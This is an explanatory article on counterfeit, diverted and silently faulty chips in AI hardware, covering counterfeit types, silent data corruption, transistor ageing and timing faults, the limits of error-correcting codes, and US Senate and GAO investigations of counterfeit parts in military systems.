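# Hardware integrity risks for AI systems built from counterfeit or diverted chips

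## What counterfeit, diverted and silently faulty chips are

An AI system has hardware integrity when its chips match their markings and paperwork and compute correctly. To get such chips, most large buyers use the authorised channel, meaning the chip maker or distributors it has approved. Others buy from brokers, resellers and repair shops because a chip is scarce, export rules forbid the sale, the price is lower, or the maker stopped producing the part years ago. These sources sometimes supply relabelled second-hand chips, factory rejects or smuggled chips. Some of these chips may also give wrong results without raising an error, so the software keeps running with bad numbers. This risk applies to the data centres that train AI models and to the weapons, vehicles and drones that run them.

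### Accelerators, stacked memory and programmable logic

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through example data, and inference applies the finished weights to new inputs. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and AI accelerators are chips built for it. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Inside an H100, tensor cores multiply blocks of matrices, more general arithmetic units do the remaining calculations, and small, fast memories (registers and caches) supply both with data. Developers connect thousands of such chips for a single job. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3 405B model, according to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how hardware faults disturb training. Because the chips share one computation, a fault in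 a single server can disrupt the whole run.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips in the same package as the accelerator. It holds the model's weights and intermediate results, which the processor has to read much faster than ordinary server memory allows. Data-centre GPUs protect this stored data with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a flipped bit, but the codes don't cover the processor's arithmetic. HBM can also fail outright. Meta (2025) attributes more than 66% of the interruptions to Llama 3 training to hardware failures, including failures of HBM.

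A programmable logic chip (FPGA) leaves the factory with no fixed function. Engineers load a configuration that connects its logic blocks into the circuit they want, and they can change it later. In a drone, a radar or a vehicle, an FPGA typically cleans up sensor signals before they reach an AI model, and it can run a small neural network itself with little delay. Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD) were the main sellers, according to Electronic Design's *Owner of Independent Distributor Charged for Counterfeit Chips Scheme*, which also lists missile defence systems and satellites among the uses. Military equipment often stays in service after its chips are discontinued, when only distributors, some of them unauthorised, still hold stock.

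### Seven kinds of counterfeit

The usual classification of counterfeit chips comes from Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*. They start from a broad definition, which takes in unauthorised copies, parts that miss the maker's performance standards, used or defective parts sold as new or working, and parts with false markings or documents. From it they derive seven types, which Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, describe more fully:

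- Recycled: someone pulls a used chip from a discarded circuit board, cleans it and sells it as new.
- Remarked: someone strips the printed markings from a chip, resurfaces the package and prints new markings that show a different grade, date, model or maker. The chip underneath may be unused.
- Overproduced: a foundry or packaging company makes more chips than its contract allows and sells the surplus, often without the full set of tests.
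- Out-of-spec or defective: a chip fails the maker's tests, and an insider or a thief sells it when the maker should have destroyed or downgraded it.
- Cloned: a counterfeiter copies the design, either by reverse engineering or from stolen design files.
- Forged documentation: a seller falsifies certificates, test records or revision histories.
- Tampered: someone alters the chip or its firmware to plant a backdoor or a circuit that fails at a chosen moment.

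Recycled and remarked parts together make up more than 80% of counterfeit incidents, according to a figure that Guin and colleagues cite. That figure includes only incidents that people caught and reported, and a sanded package is easier to spot than an overproduced chip from the genuine production line.

Recycled, remarked and out-of-spec chips matter most for reliability. A recycled chip has already used up part of its working life and then been through a hot, rough removal. A remarked chip may run in conditions its maker never approved it for, and an out-of-spec chip has already failed a test. In tampering, an adversary designs the malfunction and tries to hide it, so the search for planted circuits belongs to hardware security and needs its own methods.

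### Counterfeit, diverted and faulty

A counterfeit chip is one whose identity, origin, grade, condition or paperwork someone has misrepresented. A diverted chip is usually genuine but reached its user outside the authorised channel or against export rules. A faulty chip computes wrongly, at least some of the time. Because these terms describe a seller's claims, a chip's route and its physical behaviour respectively, a chip can fit one description without fitting the others.

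| Chip | Counterfeit? | Diverted? | Faulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, genuine GPU smuggled under a false label | Not as far as its buyer is concerned | Yes | The label gives no reason to think so |
| Worn GPU sold as new | Yes (recycled) | Usually | Unknown without testing |
| Commercial-grade FPGA marked as military grade | Yes (remarked) | Usually | Perhaps only in extreme heat or cold |

The smuggled GPU closely resembles those described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Read literally, Guin and colleagues' definition would make these GPUs counterfeit, since their markings and documents were false.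 *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), a standard clause in U.S. defence contracts, defines counterfeits more narrowly. It requires that someone knowingly passed the part off as an authentic, unmodified product of the original manufacturer or a source it authorised, whereas these labels hid Nvidia's name. Such a scheme is meant to deceive customs officers, while the final buyer expects an Nvidia GPU and receives one. "Diverted" is therefore the better word, and the false label does not affect whether the chip works.

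The worn GPU is a counterfeit under either definition, because the defence clause expressly covers used parts represented as new. Guin and colleagues expect such parts to fail sooner than new ones but allow that they may work at first, so the GPU may still compute correctly. The best-documented parallel, which involves smaller chips, is the case described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* (2019). The defendant, Rogelio Vasquez, sold old circuits from discarded boards as new Xilinx, Intel and Analog Devices parts, after Chinese suppliers had sanded off the markings and printed new ones. He also had a testing laboratory prepare a second report that left out the checks that would have exposed the parts. His chips were recycled, remarked and falsely documented, so the seven types overlap in practice.

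Whether an FPGA is faulty depends partly on where it is used. Makers guarantee commercial-grade chips over a modest temperature range and military-grade chips over a much wider one. A commercial chip with a military marking may be brand new and work perfectly on a laboratory bench, then give wrong results in an aircraft at high altitude. The higher price of military-grade chips makes the fraud attractive. According to the trade news site Evertiq, a man whom American authorities accused of trafficking in counterfeit chips asked an undercover agent for 22 military-grade Xilinx chips at $37,000 each. False marking and actual defects sometimes occur together. Electronic Specifier reported that Xilinx, in a lawsuit against the contract manufacturer Flextronics, alleged that many of the FPGAs in question carried markings for more expensive, higher-performing models and that some were defective.

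A chip can also have one of these properties without the others. Authorised distributors have come across counterfeit parts, so a counterfeit need not be diverted. Genuine chips from authorised sources can be faulty. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) attributes wrong results in ordinary computing to test escapes, which are defective chips that passed the factory's tests. Some counterfeits are too crude to be silently faulty. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, describes a graphics card whose processor was a piece of plastic. A card like that cannot compute at all, so its owner finds out as soon as it is installed, which makes it less worrying than a chip that works nearly all the time.

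### Silent data corruption

Engineers distinguish a fault (a physical flaw or disturbance) from an error (a wrong value inside the system) and a failure (wrong service to the user). *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates the difference with an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose a defect holds the output at 0. For three of the four possible input combinations, 0 is the right answer and the defect has no effect. When both inputs are 1, the gate produces an error, which becomes a failure only if the system's final decision depends on it. Whether a faulty chip produces errors therefore depends on its data, so it can pass a test that never uses the data that exposes the flaw.

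*CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a tool for simulating processor faults, distinguishes five outcomes of a fault. A masked fault leaves the result unchanged. In a timeout, the program fails to finish on time. In a crash, the system shuts down. In a detected unrecoverable error, the system detects the fault but cannot repair the damage. In silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and there is no warning. Crashes and detected errors delay work, but unlike SDC, they give operators a reason to inspect the machine.

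Silent errors vary enormously in size. AI chips store numbers in a floating-point format, where some bits (the exponent) set the scale and others (the mantissa) supply the digits. In an example from Tyagi and colleagues, flipping one exponent bit turns 3.141 into 3,248, while flipping a mantissa bit reduces precision only slightly.

Silent data corruption (SDC) can later cause a visible failure. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, in which a GPU corrupted the values that determine how much data goes to each part of a model. The program crashed shortly afterwards because two blocks of data no longer matched in size, and the error message pointed to correct code. The event still counts as SDC because the hardware gave no signal when it computed wrongly.

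Faults also differ in how long they last. Transient faults occur once. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on detecting defects while a program runs, traces them to neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from packaging materials, which can flip a bit without damaging the chip. Intermittent faults come and go with temperature, voltage or workload. Vinciguerra and colleagues give the example of a loose solder joint. Intermittent faults are often an early sign of a permanent fault. Permanent faults, such as a burnt-out transistor, are always present and come from manufacturing defects, ageing or design bugs. A design bug affects most or all chips of a batch, genuine or not.

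Researchers define transient, intermittent and permanent faults differently. Meta applies "transient" to faults that appear only under certain loads or temperatures, which most of the literature would call intermittent. Tyagi and colleagues treat intermittent faults as permanent ones that appear only at some voltages or clock speeds. The line between permanent and intermittent faults is also unclear in real hardware. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the same computation on defective GPUs, some gave a wrong result every time and others about once in a hundred million repetitions.

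Cosmic rays strike new and old chips at about the same rate. If recycled, remarked or out-of-spec chips do produce more errors, the extra errors should come mainly from intermittent and permanent faults caused by wear, damage or operation outside approved limits.

### The argument in four steps

The concern about such chips in AI systems rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Counterfeit or diverted chips get into AI systems.
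2. They compute wrongly more often than chips from authorised sources.
3. The errors go unnoticed.
4. The errors do harm, by spoiling training or by producing wrong decisions in use.

The conclusion is weaker if any step fails. If the chips are present but no less reliable, diversion is a problem for export control but not for correctness. If operators catch the errors quickly, the consequences are repairs and lost time.

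Criminal cases, seizures, incident reports and journalism are relevant to the first claim. They can establish that such chips reach buyers, but they are weak evidence of how many do, because they cover only the cases someone discovered. Trials of inspection methods and audits of supply-chain rules help show how many suspect chips get past a careful buyer.

The second claim is the hardest to test, since no public study has measured the silent fault rate of counterfeit or diverted AI chips. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose a cluster has *N* chips, a fraction *q* of ordinary chips corrupt data silently, a share *s* of the cluster is recycled, and recycled chips are *k* times as likely to be faulty. The expected number of silently faulty chips is then

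*N* × *q* × (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*).

Meta reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices but gives no time period. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about 16 faulty ones. If a tenth of the cluster were recycled (*s* = 0.1) and recycled chips were 10 times as likely to be faulty (*k* = 10), the number would be about 30. If *k* were 1, it would stay at 16. These values of *s* and *k* are invented, and the only evidence on *k* is indirect, from the physics of wear and records of how ordinary fleets age. In the ByteDance records, three quarters of silent data corruption cases surfaced after deployment, many of them around a year in. This hints that *k* could be above 1 for second-hand GPUs, which arrive with months or years of use.

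Evidence on the third claim comes from data-centre operators, who have compared what their routine tests catch with what they later trace to bad hardware, and from trials of checks that run alongside the computation.

Controlled experiments address the fourth. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent errors and compared them with healthy machines. Tyagi and colleagues simulated hardware faults in software across 7,664 training runs. Because both approaches start with a fault, they can show how a faulty chip affects a model but not how often counterfeit or diverted chips are faulty.

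## Theory: why used, remarked and out-of-spec chips can compute wrongly

Physics partly supports the claim that counterfeit chips compute wrongly more often than chips from authorised sources. Use gradually damages a chip's transistors and wires, and a worn chip usually slows down before it stops working. Because the chip runs on a fixed clock, a circuit that has become too slow can pass on a wrong value without any error signal. A chip with false markings can produce wrong values in the same way from its first day of use if its new owner runs it faster, hotter or colder than its maker intended.

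### The bathtub curve

Reliability engineers often describe ageing with a plot of failure rate against time. The failure rate is the chance that a working unit fails in the next short interval. For most products the plot looks like the side view of a bathtub, according to *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. The rate starts high and falls over several weeks to a few months as units with manufacturing flaws fail. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and climbs as materials wear out. *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, a review of chip ageing by Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), puts the start of the climb at 7 to 10 years of operation.

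Guin and colleagues expect recycled chips to fail sooner than new ones. The curve gives a reason to expect this, because recycled chips have already used up part of their working life. The argument is weaker for a lightly used chip. A GPU that has run for a year has outlived the early-failure period, which a new GPU still has to go through, so it might even be safer over the next month. The worry is better founded for chips with many years of service and for chips newly damaged during removal from their boards.

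The curve is also only a rough guide. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* describes it as a visual model, because chip makers rarely have enough short-term and long-term data to fit it to an actual product. It also includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it may miss a chip that runs for years and occasionally gets a multiplication wrong.

### Four ways in which a chip ages

A transistor is a switch whose gate, a small electrode, sits on a very thin insulating layer above a silicon channel. Current flows through the channel when the gate voltage passes the threshold voltage. A higher threshold reduces the current at the same supply voltage, so the transistor switches more slowly. Two of the four main ageing mechanisms work mostly by raising the threshold.

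Bias temperature instability (BTI) occurs while a voltage is applied to a transistor's gate. Charge gets trapped in the gate insulator, and defects form where the insulator meets the silicon. Part of the damage heals when the voltage is removed. Babu and colleagues give a formula in which the threshold voltage shift grows with time raised to the power 0.17, so a transistor under constant conditions reaches about two thirds of its ten-year shift within the first year.

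Hot carrier injection (HCI) happens when a transistor switches. The strong electric field accelerates some electrons (or holes, their positive counterparts) enough to enter the insulator or break bonds at its edge. This damage does not heal. It typically grows as time raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.7, so it builds up more steadily than BTI.

The size of the shifts depends on the technology and the operating voltage. In *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated ten years of use for a matrix-multiplication circuit with 14-nanometre transistors. At a constant 0.9 volts, the threshold voltage rose by 73 millivolts in the circuit's p-type transistors, mostly through BTI, and by 46 millivolts in its n-type ones. Some chips use sensors to detect the slowdown and raise their supply voltage to compensate. This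 restores the speed but also accelerates the ageing. In the simulation, the shifts grew to 105 and 85 millivolts. A second-hand chip of this kind may have little room left to raise its voltage further.

Dielectric breakdown is the gradual failure of the insulator. Defects accumulate until they form a conducting path from the gate to the silicon. At first the path only leaks, which wastes power and slows the transistor. Later the leakage current heats the path, the heat creates more defects, and the transistor permanently stops working.

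Electromigration affects the wires. A dense current pushes metal atoms along with it, leaving gaps in some places and bumps in others. A gap raises the wire's resistance and can eventually cut it, and a bump can touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit. The usual estimate of the mean time to failure is Black's equation:

mean time to failure = (*A* / *J*ⁿ) × exp(*E* / *kT*),

where *A* depends on the wire, *J* is the current density, *E* is the energy an atom needs to move, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. For copper, *n* is between 1 and 2, so doubling the current density cuts the expected life to between a half and a quarter. Babu and colleagues note that resistance stays steady for a long time and then jumps, which makes the damage hard to see coming. It occurs mainly in the wires that supply power. When their resistance rises, less voltage reaches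 the transistors, and the circuit slows down as if the transistors themselves had aged.

### How a late signal becomes a wrong number

A processor holds the intermediate values of a computation in small storage cells called flip-flops. At every tick of the clock, each flip-flop captures the value at its input. Signals travel from one flip-flop to the next through a path of logic gates, and the path's delay is the sum of the gates' delays. The result has to arrive slightly before the tick. If it arrives late, the flip-flop can capture the old value again, as *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) illustrates. Nothing in the old value's bits marks it as out of date, so the next stage computes with it.

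Signals can also change too early. A flip-flop needs its input to stay still for a moment after the clock tick, and a signal that changes during that moment can corrupt the value. Ageing can cause this error even though it slows the chip, because it slows some paths more than others. According to *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026), typical temperature differences of 10 to 15 °C across a chip cause this uneven ageing, which leads to both late and early signals. Designers who assume uniform ageing would miss these errors.

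A standard formula connects the threshold voltage to the delay of a gate:

delay ∝ *V* / (*V* − *V*ₜₕ)^α,

where *V* is the supply voltage, *V*ₜₕ the threshold voltage and α a number that describes how strongly the current depends on the gap between them. It comes from the transistor model of Sakurai and Newton (1990), in *Alpha-Power Law MOSFET Model and its Applications to CMOS Inverter Delay*. They found that α falls from about 2 towards 1 as transistors shrink, and measured 1.2 and 1.5 for the n-type and p-type transistors of one generation.

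Take a supply of 0.75 volts, α = 1.3 and a threshold that ageing has raised from 0.30 to 0.33 volts. The supply voltage in the numerator cancels, so the ratio of the new delay to the old is

(0.45 / 0.42)^1.3 ≈ 1.09.

The path has become about 9% slower. If the maker set the clock so that the slowest path had 8% to spare when new, that path now finishes too late whenever the data depends on it, while shorter paths still work. These values are illustrative, and small changes to them reverse the outcome. With α = 1.1, the delay grows by 7.9% and the chip still computes correctly.

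The formula also helps explain why such faults come and go. At a 0.60-volt supply, the same 30-millivolt shift adds about 15% to the delay. A GPU changes its voltage and clock speed with its workload, so an aged path may be fast enough at one setting and too slow at another. Tyagi and colleagues say such timing faults are a particular concern in advanced chips, where designers run close to the limits of voltage and frequency.

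Whether an aged chip still computes correctly therefore depends heavily on its guardband, the reserve that designers leave for ageing. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) simulated a small digit-recognition network built directly in 14-nanometre hardware. They ran it at the fastest clock the unaged circuit allowed, with no guardband. At 0.8 volts, accuracy dropped by 30% once the ageing level, the share of time that the transistors spend under stress, reached 30%, and by up to 70% at an ageing level of 35%. When the researchers lengthened the clock period by less than 3%, accuracy stayed stable until almost the end of life. Commercial chips have guardbands, so the losses in the simulation illustrate what happens after ageing has used up the reserve.

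### Heat and the speed of ageing

A chip's temperature history matters as much as its age. To compare two temperatures, engineers use the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration factor = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ is the lower and *T*₂ the higher temperature in kelvin, *E* is the activation energy of the ageing process and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses 0.7 electronvolts to convert laboratory tests into years of normal use, so that one hour at 125 °C counts as 77 hours at 55 °C.

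With the same 0.7 electronvolts, a GPU that runs at 90 °C (363 K) ages exp(1.30), or about 3.7, times as fast as one that runs at 70 °C (343 K). Three years at 90 °C then age a chip as much as 11 years at 70 °C. A buyer who knows only the manufacturing date could misjudge the chip's effective age several-fold.

If the threshold shift grows with time to the power 0.17, as in the BTI formula, 3.7 times the effective age makes the hotter chip's shift only about 25% larger. The chip is not necessarily 3.7 times as slow, either. Other mechanisms respond differently, and NIST warns that one acceleration factor is unlikely to fit more than one of them. Babu and colleagues give activation energies of 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts for electromigration in copper, so going from 70 to 90 °C would speed it up by a factor of 4 to 9.

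### From each type of counterfeit to a fault

Recycled chips combine wear with rough handling. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, the slowest path of a circuit became about 10% slower in its first year at room temperature and 17% slower after four years. This slowdown is large enough for delay tests to identify used chips. A chip sold as new after one year of use would already have more than half of the four-year slowdown. Because the slowdown is smaller over the next three years, a genuine chip with a generous guardband may still work well for its second owner.

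Removing a chip from its old board can also damage it. I-Connect007's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile*, a guide to salvaging components, warns that moisture collects inside chip packages over time. If a worker heats the package without baking it dry first, the moisture turns to steam and can crack the package or separate its layers. Static electricity can also damage the chip. A cracked connection may work when cool but lose contact when warm, causing intermittent faults that a quick check at room temperature would miss.

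A remarked chip can compute wrongly even without wear. After manufacture, the maker tests each chip and assigns it a speed grade and a temperature range. A false marking for a higher speed grade leads the buyer to set a shorter clock period, and signals on the slowest path may then arrive too late, as they do in an aged chip. Temperature also matters because it changes the threshold voltage and how easily current flows. Guin and colleagues report a chip that failed at −35 °C although it was rated for colder temperatures, a defect they thought might be related to counterfeiting.

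A chip sold at a lower grade may still work at a higher one, because the maker may never have tested it there. Some remarked chips will therefore work throughout the range stated in their false markings, and others will work most of the time.

Out-of-spec chips have the most direct link to wrong results, because they have already failed the maker's tests. The effect depends on the defect. A chip that draws too much power may still calculate correctly, while one with a broken transistor may have a point in its circuit stuck permanently at 0 or 1. Tyagi and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a partly damaged transistor or wire adds only a small delay, much as ageing does. Overproduced chips that did not go through the full set of tests also belong in this category, because they still include the defective chips that the factory would have removed.

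In a simulation at Nvidia, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*) modelled part of a data-centre GPU gate by gate, forced single points in its logic to 0 or 1 to represent fixed defects, and ran 63 small test programs. The faults that had any effect caused about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption and about 28,000 hangs or detected errors, so nearly half of the outcomes were silent. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, mostly because a fault in the control logic had stopped an operation from running. In the other wrong values, the low-order bits flipped most often, so many of the errors were small. Sarmadi and colleagues found the reverse in their aged circuit, where timing errors hit the high-order bits more often. Their study used a simpler number format and a different type of fault, so ageing and manufacturing defects may produce different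 patterns of error.

In a representative test program, data could reach only 1,507 of 6,925 possible fault sites, so a buyer who runs a single benchmark on a suspect GPU would leave most such sites untested.

None of these mechanisms applies to a diverted chip that is new, genuine and properly handled, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to make more arithmetic errors than the same model bought through the authorised channel.

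### Removal, reballing and replaced memory

Applying general advice on salvaged components to a large AI accelerator relies on inference from how its package is built, because the public literature has no measurements of reworked packages with HBM.

In such a package, the processor and several memory stacks usually sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon, which rests on a larger base. Thousands of solder balls connect the base to the circuit board. Moving the package to another board requires heating it several times to melt it off, attach fresh solder balls (reballing) and solder it down again. Silicon, base and board expand by different amounts when hot, so a large package bends, which strains its joints. Replacing a memory stack heats the processor next to it again.

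A broken signal connection will often stop the chip from working, which the owner notices. Broken power connections are more worrying because the chip can keep running with them. Many solder balls share the job of supplying power, so a few cracked ones may only lower the voltage in some places. By the delay formula, if 0.72 volts reach the transistors instead of 0.75, an unworn path with a threshold of 0.30 volts becomes about 5% slower. If ageing has also raised the threshold to 0.33 volts, the combined slowdown is about 16%, so wear and bad joints can together slow a path considerably even if neither is severe.

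A replacement memory stack has its own unknown history and may be used or out of spec. But the GPU is more likely to detect the stack's errors, because it checks the data it reads from memory.

### What error-correcting codes protect

A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of stored data, enough to repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. The hardware calculates the check bits when it writes a value and compares them with the value when reading it back. If a bit has flipped in between, the two no longer match.

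Error-correcting memory can't detect arithmetic errors because they happen before the hardware calculates the check bits. Suppose a multiplier should calculate 6 × 7 = 42 but returns 40 because a signal arrived late. The hardware then calculates check bits for 40 and stores both, so they match when it reads them back. The code could have repaired a 42 that changed to 40 in memory, since the two numbers differ by only one bit in binary.

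Extending the code to the calculation itself is difficult because multiplication mixes the bits of its inputs, and the check bits of a product cannot be computed from the usual check bits of the two numbers. The straightforward alternative is to repeat the calculation. According to Tung and colleagues, this takes twice the computation to detect an error and three times to correct it, which few owners of large GPU clusters would accept.

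The 25,000 silent corruptions occurred even though the simulated GPU had error-correcting codes in its caches and memory. Some came from faults in the logic around the caches, which decides what data to fetch and where to put it. A fault there can deliver an intact block of data from the wrong address, with valid check bits. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit, so a code that corrects single-bit errors could not have repaired most of them, even if it had covered the results.

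Error-correcting codes are still useful against worn chips, because decaying memory tends to produce a rising count of corrected errors that an operator can monitor. Worn or defective arithmetic circuits produce no such count, so a counterfeit chip is most likely to make unnoticed errors in these circuits.

### The missing rate

Estimating a fault rate from this theory would require knowing the chip model's guardband, each chip's temperature and voltage history, the damage from its removal, and which paths the owner's software uses. Makers seldom publish guardbands, and a dishonest seller hides a chip's history and removal damage. Laboratory ageing cannot fully replace this information, because reliable parts fail so rarely that engineers have to test them at high stress and calculate back to normal use, with a separate acceleration factor for each type of failure. Testing more parts does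 not help much by itself. NIST points out that a test in which 5 out of 10 units fail provides more information than one in which 2 out of 1,000 fail.

The problem is worse for silent faults, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can count it. Suppose a researcher had 2,000 recycled GPUs and 2,000 new ones, and the new ones had silent corruption faults at Meta's rate of about one per thousand devices. If recycling made faults ten times as common, the expected counts would be 20 and 2, a clear difference. If recycling only doubled the rate, the expected counts would be 4 and 2, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

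## Investigations and reporting data: counterfeit parts in military and civilian supply chains

Counterfeit chips have reached American military aircraft, missile computers and government networks. Public records describe in some detail how they got there, but contain much less information about how often this happens or what the chips did once they were running. The best-documented cases involve memory chips, programmable logic, transistors and network equipment. None involves an AI accelerator, so the cases are most relevant to weapons and vehicles, where an AI model depends on many smaller chips around it.

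### The Senate inquiry

In March 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee announced an investigation into counterfeit electronics in the Defense Department's supply chain. Its staff asked several large defence contractors, and some of their testing companies, for cases of suspected counterfeits they had found over a two-year period. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering a million parts, according to the record of the committee's November 2011 hearing, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012). The committee published its final report in May 2012. The cases dated from 2009 and 2010, and the final count was above one million parts, according to AINonline's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012).

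The staff then picked about 100 cases and used purchase orders and invoices to trace the parts from the contractor back through each earlier supplier. More than 70% of the trails ended in China, and most of the others ended at known resale points for Chinese parts in Canada and the United Kingdom. Because the staff chose the 100 cases, the 70% figure may not hold for all 1,800. The trails also show only where the sellers were, and the chips may have come from elsewhere. Much of the raw material was electronic waste that the United States and other countries had shipped to China, where workers stripped the boards and cleaned and remarked the chips.

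The committee blamed the defence industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors, according to Stars and Stripes' *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that many of the cases involved Air Force equipment, including the RQ-4 Global Hawk drone.

### Three aircraft and a missile

L-3 Display Systems supplied the cockpit displays that show engine status, fuel use and warning messages on the C-27J, a military transport plane. In November 2010 the company noticed that the failure rate of one memory chip in the displays had risen from 8.5% to 27%. The same type of chip had failed on an aircraft in service that June. A laboratory examined the failed chip and others from its lot and found several abnormalities, including a fresh coating on top, which counterfeiters use to hide sanding marks. By then L-3 had put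 chips from the lot into more than 500 displays for four types of aircraft. A failing chip could degrade the image, lose data or blank the screen.

The chips had come from a company in Shenzhen through a distributor in California. The Shenzhen company selected 18 chips for the distributor to test, and these were genuine. It then sold another 10,000, which L-3 accepted without further testing.

L-3's failure rates are the closest these records come to a measured comparison between counterfeit and ordinary chips. Assuming 8.5% was the normal rate, counterfeits failed about 3.2 times as often as ordinary chips if every chip in the later period was counterfeit, and about 5.4 times as often if only half were. But the 8.5% figure may itself include counterfeits, because it is high for a memory chip and L-3 had already discovered another counterfeit lot from the same Shenzhen company in October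 2009. The rates also count only failures that L-3 noticed, and silent errors need not rise in the same proportion.

The P-8A is a Boeing 737 that the Navy uses to hunt submarines. In December 2009, an ice detection module failed on Boeing's flight line because a chip had fallen out of its socket. BAE Systems, which made the module, examined dozens of other chips from the same lot, all marked as Xilinx devices. They were used parts that someone had probably sanded and re-marked to look new. Many had bent leads, and chips that should have been identical differed in size. BAE had bought about 300 of them from a California testing company, which it had also hired to screen them for signs of counterfeiting. The company screened only the first 50 before sending the rest. BAE told Boeing in January 2010, but Boeing didn't tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had asked about the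 parts.

Raytheon learned from the committee's inquiry that its night-vision units for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter contained suspect transistors. Nobody had noticed a malfunction. The transistors had passed from Shenzhen through distributors in the United Kingdom and California to a company in Massachusetts, which sent them to a recycler as electronic scrap. The recycler sold them as new because they seemed to be in their original packaging. A subcontractor in Texas built them into filters for Raytheon, and one of the finished units went to a warship in the Pacific. According to the Navy, a failed filter could disable the night vision, which the helicopter needed to fly surface attack missions with its Hellfire missiles. An independent laboratory had warned the recycler that other transistors from the lot were suspect, but the recycler did not tell the subcontractor.

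An electrical test exposed the suspect memory chips in the interceptor missiles of the THAAD defence system. According to Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, one chip out of several hundred did not perform correctly, and the investigation that followed cast suspicion on the whole lot. The repair involved about 800 parts and cost $2.7 million. One mission computer had already flown in a flight test. The agency told the committee that if the chips had failed in use, the missile would probably have failed too. O'Reilly also testified that the agency knew of no failure caused by a counterfeit part and had no sign of counterfeits in missile defence equipment already in the field.

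Witnesses disagreed about how much a counterfeit matters once it has passed its tests. A Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts tend to be as reliable as new ones, and L-3's chief engineer for the C-27J said system testing would show whether a part worked. Xilinx replied that its chips might have latent damage from the heat of removal and that their remaining life would be next to impossible to predict. Samsung, the original maker of the memory chips in the L-3 displays, said such parts could not be relied on to work properly, or at all. Both manufacturers have a commercial reason to discourage purchases outside the authorised channel, but the physics of ageing supports their view, because a test shows that a chip works today and gives little information about how much of its guardband is left.

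The share of bad chips also varied greatly between lots. At L-3 about a quarter failed, while the THAAD test caught one in several hundred. Thomas Sharpe, vice president of the parts distributor SMT Corporation, reported that on a 2008 visit to the Shenzhen electronics market, an interpreter told him local buyers accepted that up to 15% of counterfeits might not work at all, in return for a 70% saving. That is hearsay, but it fits a trade in which most of the goods work well enough to sell. A single multiplier for how much worse counterfeit chips are than ordinary ones would therefore be misleading, since the difference seems to depend heavily on what the seller did to each lot.

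### Sixteen undercover purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, to find out what a buyer would receive when ordering military-grade parts online. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators set up a fictitious company with invented employees, a website and a mailing address, then applied to join three internet platforms that connect buyers with sellers of electronic parts. Two admitted the company and one refused. None contacted its references.

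The investigators made 16 purchases in three categories, each time asking for new parts in their original packaging:

| What GAO ordered | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real part numbers for rare or obsolete parts | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers with a date after production had ended | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Invented part numbers | 4 | Sellers shipped parts that do not officially exist |

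SMT Corporation's laboratory examined the 12 purchases in the first two categories. "Suspect counterfeit" is the strongest term an independent laboratory uses. One order was for a memory chip that has been used in at least 41 weapon systems, including the Trident submarine. When the laboratory opened two of the chips, it found silicon marked with a competitor's name and a different part number, with a copyright date of 1986 on one piece and 1992 on the other. On a signal-switching chip, a solvent dissolved the top coating and uncovered the remains of another manufacturer's markings.

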